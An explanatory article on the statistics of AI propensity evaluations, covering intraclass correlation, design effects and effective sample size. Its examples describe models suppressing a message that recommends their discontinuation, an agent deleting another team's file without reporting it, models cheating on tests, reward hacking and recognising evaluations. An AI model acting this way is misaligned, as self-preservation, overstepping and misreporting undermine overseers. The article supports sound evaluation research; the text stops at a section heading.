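# Few scenarios, many rollouts: clustered data in AI propensity evaluations

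## How a propensity evaluation produces its data

A propensity evaluation tests how often an AI model does something undesirable when it has the opportunity, whereas a capability evaluation tests whether the model can do it at all. One model may be able to write malicious code but never do so unprompted, while another may attempt sabotage that it lacks the skill to finish. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) describes this as the difference between "can-do" and "would-do". AI companies, government institutes and independent testing firms run propensity evaluations on large language models, mostly those acting as agents, which use software tools over many steps to finish a task.

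The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), part of a voluntary code for providers of the most advanced models, also uses the term. It describes propensities as a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways, and its examples range from discriminatory bias to lawlessness and collusion with other AI systems. Under the code, evaluation results should be accurate within the test setting, and large enough samples count as evidence of that. Results should also be a usable guide to behaviour outside the test, and diverse test environments count as evidence of that. Propensity evaluations usually have large samples, but diversity is harder to achieve because of how evaluators produce the data.

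### From scenario to rate

A propensity evaluation starts with a scenario, a constructed situation in which the model acts, with instructions, tools, files and simulated people. In a scenario from *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the model was an assistant on the office messaging service Slack and chose which messages a chief executive should see. One message recommended discontinuing the assistant, and a model that suppressed it counted as misbehaving. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a more mundane case, in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files shared by several software teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

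A scenario has to offer a real choice, or it measures skill instead of inclination. Sehwag and colleagues gave the model two tools that could both complete the task, one safe and one harmful, with an explicit warning against the harmful one. The safe tool then kept returning errors, and the scenario added pressure such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno calls such staged situations stress tests and warns against reading them as ordinary use.

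The evaluator then runs the model through the scenario many times, and each complete run is called a rollout. A language model writes by randomly drawing one word or word fragment at a time, with probabilities it computes from the text so far, so two rollouts that start from identical files can diverge early and end differently. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are, and Järviniemi and colleagues left it at the default of 1 for every model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide to testing language models, advises against setting it to zero to reduce variation between rollouts, because this changes the behaviour under study. For example, a model that gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time would give only the more common answer at temperature zero.

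Next, a judge labels each rollout as misbehaviour or not. The judge is normally another language model, because there are thousands of transcripts to read. Järviniemi and colleagues used GPT-5. They gave it a specific description of the behaviour to look for in each situation, compared its labels with their own, and reworded the instructions until misclassifications were rare. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) used an automated monitor to check whether models broke the rules of cybersecurity tests. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cases of cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many it missed. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some cases. Extra rollouts do not correct this kind of error. If the judge's instructions misdescribe what counts as misbehaviour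 in one scenario, the same mistake can recur in every rollout of it.

Each run scores 1 if the model misbehaves and 0 otherwise, and the average score is the misbehaviour rate. Published results are often summarised as this single figure. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) is the security startup Gray Swan's public record of its tests. Its headline number for cheating is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, that number is 0.8%.

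### Why scenarios are few and rollouts many

Researchers have to design and debug a scenario and check that it is realistic, and much of the effort goes into getting any misbehaviour to appear. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw none in the first versions of their tests. Some situations needed only a couple of changes, but for others the team rewrote substantial portions or tried around a dozen modifications. They also wanted to vary twelve features of each situation separately, such as whether the model was under threat of replacement and whether a human would review its actions. They found it hard to invent situations in which all twelve made sense, and they name this as the biggest bottleneck on the number of essentially different environments they could study. As AISI acknowledges in *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, when researchers find a behaviour by searching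 for it, its frequency in ordinary use remains unclear.

Evaluators also need a way to judge how convincing their scenarios are, because a model that recognises a test may act differently from how it would in real use. For the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), AISI collected records of its own staff's work with the coding agent Claude Code, summarised the tasks, and ran them again inside the evaluation software. This gave AISI real tasks to compare with the staged ones and a way to test whether models could tell evaluation from deployment.

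Once a scenario works, running it another two hundred times takes only computing time for the model and the judge, with no new writing. As a result, rollouts come to far outnumber scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 628,653 rollouts from 23 models, all on variations of six base scenarios.

Evaluators can also have a language model write the scenarios. Sehwag and colleagues considered it infeasible to write thousands of good ones by hand, so they built an automated pipeline, which produced 979. Software checked that each test was solvable, and people evaluated the output. Järviniemi and colleagues also say that environments simulated by a language model take much less effort to construct, though they are less structured and potentially of lower quality. Scenarios from one pipeline can have a good deal in common, so a large count can be misleading. The 979 scenarios take place in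 32 simulated workspaces, and the benchmark's advertised total of 5,874 tasks comes from combining each scenario with six kinds of pressure.

### Rollouts, variants, scenarios, environments

The data from such a study are therefore nested, with each level sitting inside a larger one.

| Level | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A simulated setting that several scenarios share | An office where an AI assistant sorts Slack messages |
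| Scenario | One constructed situation with an opportunity to misbehave | One message recommends discontinuing the assistant |
| Variant | A reworded or slightly altered copy of a scenario | The same situation, set on a different date |
| Rollout | One complete run of the model | One transcript, with one label from the judge |

Gray Swan's cheating test is structured this way. According to Faisal, its 25 scenarios belong to 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. These terms are not standardized, however. Järviniemi and colleagues reverse "scenario" and "environment", so their 11 "environments" are variations on six "scenarios". Readers comparing studies have to check which unit each count refers to.

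Variants form a separate level because small changes in wording can change the result substantially. When Sehwag and colleagues gave a harmful tool a harmless-sounding name, without changing its function or the warnings about it, the rate at which OpenAI's o4-mini chose harmful tools rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, which covers a handful of scenarios about gaming a task's scoring, also found that models were quite sensitive to simple changes in the prompt.

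Closely related situations sometimes produce almost identical rates of a behaviour, but the rates can also differ widely. Järviniemi and colleagues built three versions of the Slack situation, in which the unwelcome message recommended discontinuing the assistant, cancelling its improvements or cancelling its wider rollout. Claude Opus 4.1 suppressed the message in 22%, 23% and 22% of rollouts, so anyone who had seen one of these figures could have guessed the other two. For the same model, three situations built around a corporate email assistant gave rates of 78%, 36% and 2%.

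Rollouts of the same scenario are the most alike. They share instructions, tools, temptation and judging criteria, and differ only in the random draws (and in the wording, where there are variants). Statisticians call a group of observations with a common source of variation a cluster, so all the rollouts of one scenario form a cluster.

### Five scenarios, a thousand rollouts

In an invented data set, an evaluator writes five scenarios and runs one model through each 200 times. The number of scenarios is k = 5, the number of rollouts per scenario is m = 200, and the total number of rollouts is N = km = 1,000. There are no variants, and the judge makes no mistakes.

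| Scenario | Rollouts | Misbehaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| B | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| C | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| D | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| E | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 284 | 28.4% |

A spread this wide is realistic. In data from Järviniemi and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved in 3,180 of 3,590 rollouts of one situation and in none of 1,448 rollouts of another.

The evaluator reports a misbehaviour rate of 28.4% and wants to attach an error bar. The usual calculation begins with the variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. For scores of 0 and 1 with mean p, the variance is p(1 − p), here 0.284 × 0.716 = 0.203. From it follows the standard error, which measures how far an average typically lands from the true value by chance:

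SE = √(p(1 − p) / N) = √(0.203 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the study were repeated many times, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. Miller gives the standard formula, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here is 28.4% plus or minus 2.8 points, or about 25.6% to 31.2%. Many readers would take this for a precise measurement of how often the model misbehaves.

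The formula divides by N = 1,000, which is valid only if the thousand rollouts are independent. Two observations are independent when the result of one gives no information about the result of the other. If every rollout independently had a 28.4% chance of misbehaviour, each scenario would yield about 57 cases out of 200, and 95% of the time the count would fall between 45 and 69. All five scenarios fall outside that range. B misses it by 11, and the other four are not close to it.

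The dependence also appears in pairs of rollouts. If someone picks one of the 284 misbehaving rollouts at random and then draws another from the same scenario, the second also shows misbehaviour about 69% of the time, compared with 28.4% for a rollout drawn from the whole set. Miller warns against the same situation in question-and-answer tests. If a researcher asks each question several times and pools all the answers, the draws are not independent and the standard error cannot be trusted.

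Suppose the evaluator writes a sixth scenario and runs it 200 times. If the results match scenario A's, the total becomes 464 of 1,200 and the overall rate rises to 38.7%. If they match scenario E's, the total becomes 284 of 1,200 and the rate falls to 23.7%. Both rates lie outside the interval of 25.6% to 31.2%, although the model and the first thousand rollouts have not changed. An interval that allowed for the sixth scenario would have to be wider, by an amount that depends on what the evaluator expects that scenario to show.

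## Intraclass correlation, design effect and effective sample size

The right width for the evaluator's error bar depends on how much scenarios differ from one another, compared with how much repeated rollouts of one scenario differ. The intraclass correlation (ICC, written ρ) expresses this comparison as a single number. According to *Bias-corrected estimator for intraclass correlation coefficient*, the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced it to study the resemblance between siblings. Like siblings, rollouts of one scenario vary individually around something they have in common. An evaluator can use ρ and the number of rollouts per scenario to calculate how many independent observations the data are worth, which is about eight for the invented data set of 1,000 rollouts.

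### Splitting the variance

Suppose that each scenario i has its own misbehaviour rate, p_i, and that these rates average μ over all the scenarios the evaluator might have written. A rollout's score can differ from μ because the scenario is more or less tempting than average, which moves p_i away from μ. It can also differ because the model's random draws happened to lead towards misbehaviour or away from it, which moves the score of 0 or 1 away from p_i. These two deviations are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

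σ² = σ_b² + σ_w²

The between-scenario variance σ_b² is the variance of the rates p_i. The within-scenario variance σ_w² is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), the variance of a yes/no score with rate p_i. The ICC is the between-scenario share of the total:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

ρ is also the correlation between two rollouts of the same scenario, as *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?* shows for clustered data in general. Once the scenario is fixed, the random draws in one rollout don't affect those in another, so the two rollouts share only p_i. Their covariance, a measure of how far they vary together, is therefore σ_b², and dividing it by σ² gives ρ.

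ρ is 0 when every scenario has the same misbehaviour rate, and 200 rollouts of one scenario are then as informative as one rollout of each of 200 scenarios. ρ is 1 when the model always misbehaves in some scenarios and never in the others, so a second rollout of any scenario adds no information.

### Estimating ρ from the five scenarios

The usual estimate comes from a one-way analysis of variance, which compares two averages called mean squares. The mean square between scenarios (MSB) is m times the sum of squared distances between the scenario rates and the overall rate, divided by k − 1. The mean square within scenarios (MSW) is m times the sum of rate × (1 − rate), divided by N − k. *Analysing cluster randomised controlled trials using GLMM, GEE1, GEE2, and QIF* gives the step from these to the variance components:

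σ_w² = MSW

σ_b² = (MSB − MSW) / m

The subtraction is necessary because observed rates would vary a little by chance even if the true rates were identical. The running example uses the following quantities.

| Scenario | Rate | Squared distance from 0.284 | Rate × (1 − rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.379 | 0.090 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.013 | 0.240 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.034 | 0.090 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.070 | 0.020 |
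| E | 0.00 | 0.081 | 0.000 |
| Sum | | 0.577 | 0.440 |

MSB = 200 × 0.577 / 4 ≈ 28.9

MSW = 200 × 0.440 / 995 ≈ 0.088

σ_b² = (28.9 − 0.088) / 200 ≈ 0.144

ρ = 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.088) ≈ 0.62

So about 62% of the variance in a rollout's outcome lies between scenarios. The estimated total variance, 0.232, is larger than the 0.203 in the usual standard error formula because the analysis treats the five scenarios as a sample of all possible scenarios. The five scenarios' rates lie closer to their own average than to the average of all possible scenarios, so the analysis corrects for this by dividing by k − 1 = 4 instead of 5.

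The Fleiss–Cuzick estimator, an alternative for yes/no data, omits that correction. It divides the within-scenario variance by p(1 − p) and subtracts the result from 1, which gives 1 − 0.088/0.203 ≈ 0.57. This value reproduces the earlier result that when one rollout misbehaves, another from the same scenario has a 69% chance of misbehaving too, since 0.284 + 0.57 × 0.716 ≈ 0.69. The choice of estimator hardly matters when there are many clusters. *Large-scale survey of prion protein genetic variability in scrapie disease-free goats* measured how far goats on the same farm share gene variants, and the two approaches agreed to two decimal places for all but one position in the gene.

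According to *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, the analysis-of-variance estimate is also biased. It is too low on average, though only slightly when ρ is high. A larger problem is that five scenarios leave ρ very uncertain. Without scenario A, the estimate falls from 0.62 to 0.28, and without scenario B it rises to 0.79. The standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.93, and it assumes that scenario rates follow a bell curve, which rates bunched near zero do not. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, advise evaluators to aim for an interval of plus or minus 0.06. Narrowing the interval here would take more scenarios. More rollouts of the same five would barely help, since 200 rollouts already fix each scenario's rate to within a few points.

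### Yes/no outcomes and temperature

With a continuous measurement such as blood pressure, the spread within a group can be large or small whatever the group's average. A yes/no score has no such freedom. Its variance is p_i(1 − p_i), so a scenario's rate fixes its spread, which is greatest at 50% and vanishes at 0% and 100%. The total variance is likewise fixed at μ(1 − μ), which gives a second way to write the ICC:

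ρ = (variance of the rates p_i) / μ(1 − μ)

ρ therefore depends on how common the behaviour is, as *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* points out. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of rollouts in half the scenarios and 3% in the other half. The rates differ threefold, yet ρ is only 0.0001/0.0196, or about 0.005. Rare misbehaviour often has a small ρ like this, which can still matter when each scenario has hundreds of rollouts.

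This dependence also complicates the use of ICC as a consistency score, which Mustahsan and colleagues propose. They ran two OpenAI models with web search 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark for agents that use tools. On the hardest level, GPT-4o answered 6.6% of attempts correctly with an ICC of 0.304, and GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly with an ICC of 0.629. They conclude that GPT-5 was more consistent. However, the within-question variance is roughly (1 − ρ)μ(1 − μ), and the chance that two runs of one question disagree is twice that. By this calculation, pairs of runs disagreed about 9% of the time for GPT-4o and about 18% for GPT-5. GPT-4o had the lower ICC mainly because it almost always failed, which left little variance between or within questions.

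Readers also have to check which scale a study used to calculate ρ. Statistical software often fits yes/no data with a logistic model, which assumes a hidden continuous scale and sets the within-cluster variance at π²/3, about 3.29. For the scenarios with rates of 1% and 3%, the logistic ρ is about 0.087, or 17 times the value on the proportion scale. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* also found much larger values on the logistic scale for clinical events in British diabetes records. An error bar for a misbehaviour rate needs the proportion-scale ρ. *Sibling Models, Categorical Outcomes, and the Intra-Class Correlation* (2020) also prefers this version, because it requires no assumption about a hidden scale. The analysis-of-variance estimator produces the proportion-scale ρ directly, and *Neighborhood clustering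 of non-communicable diseases* cites evidence that this estimator performs well for both yes/no and continuous outcomes.

Temperature affects ρ through the within-scenario variance. At temperature 0, repeated rollouts of a scenario are nearly the same. Each p_i moves towards 0 or 1, so the within-scenario variance shrinks towards zero and ρ approaches 1. The scenario rates also spread further apart, so the average can become less precise. In a true/false example from Miller's guide, recounted in *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), moving from temperature 1 to temperature 0 tripled the variance of the estimate, from 1/12 to 1/4, and shifted its expected value from 2/3 to 3/4. Even at temperature 0, commercial models are not perfectly repeatable, because providers process requests in batches, which can slightly alter the arithmetic. In one demonstration cited in *GYROval*,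 1,000 runs of a single prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts.

### From correlation to the design effect

The variance of an average follows from the variances and covariances of the scores in it. The average of N scores is their sum divided by N, so its variance is the sum of all N × N covariances divided by N², where the covariance of a score with itself is its variance. In the running example there are a million terms to add, of three kinds:

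- Each of the 1,000 rollouts paired with itself contributes σ².
- Each rollout paired with one of the 199 others from its scenario contributes ρσ², and there are 199,000 such terms.
- Each rollout paired with one from a different scenario contributes zero, provided that the evaluator chose the scenarios independently of one another. There are 800,000 of these.

In general, the total is Nσ² + N(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing by N² gives

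Var(mean) = (σ²/N) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance that N independent rollouts would have. The term in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies that variance. Leslie Kish introduced the idea in 1965 for household surveys, where interviewers save on travel by questioning many people in the same district. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models that classify several texts by the same writer, and gives Kish's general definition, the actual variance of an estimate divided by its variance under simple random sampling. Standard errors grow with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 widens a confidence interval by about 22%.

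For the five scenarios, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.62, or about 124. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give the same variance:

effective sample size = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] = 1,000 / 124 ≈ 8

The standard error of the 28.4% rate becomes √(0.232 × 124 / 1,000) ≈ 0.17, or 17 percentage points, compared with 1.4 from the usual formula. A confidence interval from so few scenarios needs a further adjustment, which makes it wider still. The original error bar is too small throughout the interval for ρ. The thousand rollouts are equivalent to about 13 independent observations at the lower end, 0.37, and about five at the upper end, 0.93.

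Mustahsan and colleagues write the same variance in a form that separates its two sources:

Var(mean) = σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(km)

In the example, the between-scenario term is 0.144/5, or about 0.029, and the within-scenario term is 0.088/1,000, or about 0.00009. More than 99% of the variance comes from having only five scenarios. The between-scenario term applies only if the evaluator wants to know about scenarios beyond these five.

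### The ceiling on what rollouts can add

Additional rollouts reduce only the within-scenario term, so their benefit runs out. Dividing the top and bottom of the effective sample size by m makes the limit visible:

effective sample size = k / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

As m grows, (1 − ρ)/m approaches zero and the effective sample size approaches k/ρ. Each scenario therefore yields at most 1/ρ independent observations, however many times the evaluator runs it. With ρ = 0.62, that limit is 1.6 observations per scenario and 8.07 for all five. Ten rollouts of each scenario would give an effective sample size of 7.6, and the remaining 950 rollouts raise it to 8.05.

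The same limit applies when an evaluator asks one model-based judge about a transcript many times and takes the majority view. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item ten times. On one benchmark, the correlation between ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across 21 combinations of model and prompt, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Across all the settings the paper covers, an unlimited number of ratings would be worth an estimated 1.04 to 3.13 independent ones, though these figures extrapolate from ten ratings.

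Medical researchers met this ceiling in trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment, where the number of groups is often fixed in advance. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) shows that if a study would need n independent participants per arm, it needs more than nρ groups per arm. With fewer groups, no amount of recruitment within them will be enough. In the paper's example, a trial to raise breastfeeding rates from 40% to 50% has 20 teams of midwives per arm and would need 385 independent participants per arm. If ρ is 0.005, the minimum is only two teams, and the 20 available teams need 22 women each. If ρ is 0.07, the minimum is 27 teams, so the trial is impossible as planned, and the smallest difference that 20 teams could reliably detect is about 12 percentage points.

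By the same check, an evaluator who wants the precision of 100 independent observations needs more than 62 scenarios when ρ is 0.62 and more than 10 when ρ is 0.1.

The table shows the effective sample size of 10 scenarios with 100 rollouts each, for five values of ρ.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Ceiling k/ρ | Factor by which the standard error grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 503 | 1,000 | 1.4 |
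| 0.1 | 10.9 | 92 | 100 | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 30.7 | 33 | 33 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 60.4 | 17 | 17 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Cluster Randomization*, a guide for social scientists, illustrates the extremes of this table with 10 villages of 100 people each. If everyone in a village acts alike, the study provides about 10 pieces of information. If villagers act independently, it provides about 1,000.

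The number of scenarios is a good approximation to the effective sample size when ρ is close to 1, and it is within a factor of two for any ρ above 0.5. At ρ = 0.1 it is much too low, since 10 scenarios with 100 rollouts each have an effective sample size of about 92. The total number of rollouts is a reasonable approximation only if (m − 1)ρ is well below 1, which for 100 rollouts per scenario means a ρ well below 0.01.

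### Measured values

Clinical trial researchers are used to small intraclass correlations (ICCs). *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* found a median ICC of 0.01 across 17 studies for patients of the same medical practice, and cites an earlier estimate of 0.045. Repeated runs of a language model on the same input are much more strongly correlated than patients of the same practice.

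GYROval, by Didenko and colleagues, is the clearest case, and its design resembles a propensity evaluation. It has 225 short vignettes, each ending in a choice between two legitimate courses of action, such as a more obedient and a more independent one. The score is the share of choices that fall on one side. The team tested 20 models at temperature 0, running each vignette 30 times for most models, or 6,750 runs per model. The ICC ranged from 0.748 to 1.000 across models, with a median of 0.985. Effective sample sizes were between 214 and 296, close to the number of vignettes. Didenko and colleagues calculate that treating the runs as independent would make standard errors too small by a factor of about 5.5, roughly the square root of 30.

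An error of that size can reverse a study's conclusions. The team gave 11 of the models the same vignettes in Russian and tested whether the language changed their scores on either of two value scales, making 22 comparisons. After a correction for multiple testing, 11 comparisons remained significant when the team treated each response as an observation, but none did when they treated each vignette as one. Analyzing individual responses can detect a shift on these particular vignettes, but a claim about how language affects a model's values in general requires the vignette as the unit of analysis.

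Different questions can be as strongly correlated as repeated runs of the same text. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests whether models can recommend maintenance for industrial equipment, and derives about 45 questions from each of its diagnostic rules. Across 30 models, the ICC among questions from the same rule averaged 0.896. The design effect was about 40, which reduced the effective sample size to about 130 and widened a typical margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. None of the four closest pairs of top models differed significantly once the analysis counted each rule as one observation.

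*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, found a more moderate ICC of 0.258. With about 20 responses to each prompt, 2,400 responses had an effective sample size of 407.

Published data allow only a rough estimate of ρ for agents that misbehave at ordinary temperatures. Claude Opus 4.1's rates in the six situations described earlier from Järviniemi and colleagues imply a ρ of about 0.3, if each situation had the same number of rollouts. An estimate from six situations is very uncertain, though it suggests that the invented data set's ρ of 0.62 is high but not unrealistic.

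### What counts as the cluster

A benchmark's ICC depends on how the analyst groups the observations. If each of the six situations of Järviniemi and colleagues is its own cluster, ρ is about 0.3. If the analyst instead groups them by setting, into three Slack situations and three email situations, ρ falls to about 0.06, because the email situations differ so much from one another that knowing the setting predicts little. The smaller ρ does not make the data more informative, since each cluster now holds three times as many rollouts and only two clusters remain.

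MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, shows how much a small ρ can matter in big clusters. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, took the ten highest-ranked models on a public leaderboard and compared each with its neighbour, question by question. The clusters were the test's 14 subject categories, with about 859 questions each, and the quantity of interest was the difference between two models' scores on the same question. The median ICC of these differences was 0.001, and the range was −0.0003 to 0.036. (The estimate can be slightly negative when clusters differ less than chance alone would produce.)

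With 859 questions per cluster, the median ICC nearly doubles the variance, and the highest gives a design effect of 31.5. The highest ICC is for the models ranked fourth and fifth, which were 6.6 points apart, largely because of particular subjects. Reliably detecting a gap of that size would take 432 questions if they were independent, but it takes 13,621 once the analysis allows for subjects, which is more than the 12,032 in the test.

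Kotawala repeated the analysis with other groupings. With questions randomly assigned to 14 clusters, the ICC was about zero and the test could not separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs, the same number as without clustering. That number was six with subjects as clusters and five with each subject split in half. With four bands of difficulty as clusters, the median ICC rose to 0.019 and the test could not separate any of the nine pairs. The difficulty bands are the least convincing grouping because Kotawala defined them by the accuracy of the same ten models, so they partly reflect the outcomes under study.

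The intraclass correlation is much higher in GYROval (0.985) than in MMLU-Pro (0.001) because GYROval repeats the same vignette, whereas MMLU-Pro questions in a subject category share only a topic. The MMLU-Pro figure is also for the difference between two models, which removes whatever makes a question hard for both. A propensity evaluation can contain both kinds of similarity, since rollouts share a scenario and scenarios may share an environment, as in Gray Swan's cheating test. If scenarios in the same environment tend to have similar rates, the covariances between them are positive, and a design effect calculated by scenario is too small.

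| Study | Cluster | Observations per cluster | ρ | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didenko and colleagues | One vignette, temperature 0 | 30 or 50 | 0.75 to 1.00 | 23 to 50 |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | One maintenance rule | about 45 | 0.87 to 0.91 | about 40 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, GAIA | One question | 64 | 0.30 to 0.77 | 20 to 50 |
| *Who Gets Named* | One prompt | about 20 | 0.26 | 5.9 |
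| Kotawala | One subject, difference between two models | about 859 | −0.0003 to 0.036 | 1 to 31.5 |

### Where the simple formula stops working

The formula 1 + (m − 1)ρ assumes clusters of equal size, but evaluations often have unequal ones, as Järviniemi and colleagues' did. Using the average cluster size for m then understates the variance when ρ is positive, although *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* describes it as a reasonable substitute. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) gives the appropriate replacement, a size-weighted average equal to the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. Large clusters count for more because they contain more pairs of correlated observations. If the evaluator had run one scenario 600 times and the other four 100 times each, the plain average would still be 200, but the weighted average would be 400.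 With ρ at 0.62, the effective sample size would fall from eight to four.

Effective sample size also describes only the variance of an estimate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against using it in formulas that require a count of independent trials, such as the exact interval for a proportion. For example, eight effective observations at a rate of 28.4% would correspond to 2.3 cases of misbehaviour, but a count of cases must be a whole number. Kaur recommends methods that represent the correlation directly, such as a beta-binomial model, which gives each scenario its own rate.

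Outsiders can make these corrections only if the evaluator publishes results by cluster. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not report how many were harmful, so the harm rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, is unknown. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found that none reported enough about the correlation between results for readers to interpret those results.

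Comparisons between models need a different calculation. When several models face the same scenarios, a tempting scenario raises the rate for all of them, and much of this shared effect cancels out when one model's rate is subtracted from another's. *Who Gets Named* therefore applies no design effect to its model comparisons, because the correction would go in the wrong direction. Instead, it tests them by shuffling outcomes among the models within each prompt. The cancellation is complete only if scenarios affect every model equally. In Kotawala's data, the gap between the fourth- and fifth-ranked models varied by subject, and clustering remained a serious problem for that pair.

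Quantities other than averages can require a different correlation. Noonan studied cutoffs, such as the score that 90% of a population falls below. The variance of the share below an estimated cutoff depends on whether members of a cluster tend to fall on the same side of it, which can differ from the correlation between their scores. In one constructed example, scores within a cluster are uncorrelated, yet clustering raises the variance at the 90% cutoff by 44%. In a collection of documents, 1,000 rows of text were equivalent to about 217 independent observations at the median and about 621 at the 95th percentile, because rows from one document were less alike in whether they exceeded the higher cutoff. Noonan concludes that a data set has no single effective sample size. An evaluator who grades misbehaviour on a severity scale would need one value of ρ for the average severity and another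 for the share of rollouts above a danger threshold.

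## Whether the tested scenarios stand for a wider population

The effective sample size of eight applies only if the evaluator is making claims about scenarios beyond the five in the data set. The same thousand rollouts can support narrower claims with a much smaller error bar or none at all. Reports of propensity evaluations often don't specify the estimand, which is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. For example, "The model misbehaved in 28.4% of rollouts" could describe the five tested scenarios or predict behaviour in thousands of others.

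### Three claims from one data set

An existence claim is a claim that the model sometimes misbehaves in a given way. It needs no error bar because it contains no rate, and one genuine case is enough to establish it if others can reproduce that case. Scenario D, with 4 cases in 200 rollouts, supports such a claim as well as scenario A does with 180, but takes more runs to reproduce. At a rate of 2%, a second team would have about a one in three chance of seeing the behaviour in 20 runs of D, and a 98% chance in 200.

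A fixed-scenario claim is that the model misbehaves at an average rate p in these exact five scenarios. Its error bar only has to allow for a repetition of the study with the same five scenarios and new rollouts. Each scenario's rate p_i stays where it is, and only the model's random draws change:

Var = σ_w²/(km) = 0.088/1,000 ≈ 0.00009

SE ≈ 0.009

The 95% confidence interval runs from 26.6% to 30.2%.

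A population claim is that the model misbehaves at an average rate p in situations of this kind. The population of scenarios is the wider set of situations for which the tested ones are meant to stand. A repetition of the study would now begin with five new scenarios from that population, so the between-scenario term belongs in the variance too:

Var = σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(km)

This formula gave the earlier standard error of 0.17, which is 18 times the standard error for the fixed-scenario claim, although both come from the same data and go with the same estimate of 28.4%. The usual formula's standard error of 0.014 is far too small for the population claim. It is also too large for the fixed-scenario claim, because the formula's variance of 0.203 includes about 0.115 from differences among the five scenarios, and those differences would be the same in every repetition.

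### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues draw the same distinction for capability tests in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3. They define benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. For misbehaviour, a fixed-scenario claim corresponds to benchmark accuracy and a population claim to generalized accuracy.

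The team evaluated 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, compares the error bars for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The intervals are wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy because they include the uncertainty from selecting the questions. The summary also discusses a common shortcut, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. This makes the interval for benchmark accuracy too wide, but it is valid for generalized accuracy because it never counts repeated attempts at a question as extra questions. An evaluator who ran each scenario only once could likewise use the ordinary formula for a population claim, since the variance above reduces to σ²/k when m is 1.

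As NIST points out, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In the running example, suppose a second model faces the same five scenarios, 200 times each, and misbehaves in 95%, 20%, 10%, 2% and 0% of rollouts. Its average is 25.4%, 3.0 points lower than the first model's. For these five scenarios, the standard error of the difference is 1.2 points, so the second model is significantly better behaved. But it is worse in scenario A, much better in B and equal in the rest. Across a population of scenarios, differences this uneven give a standard error of about 4.4 points, so the comparison is inconclusive.

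NIST asks evaluators to state which of the two measures they are using, but does not prescribe either. It notes that evaluators often want to treat their questions as representative of a larger set.

### The same problem in psychology

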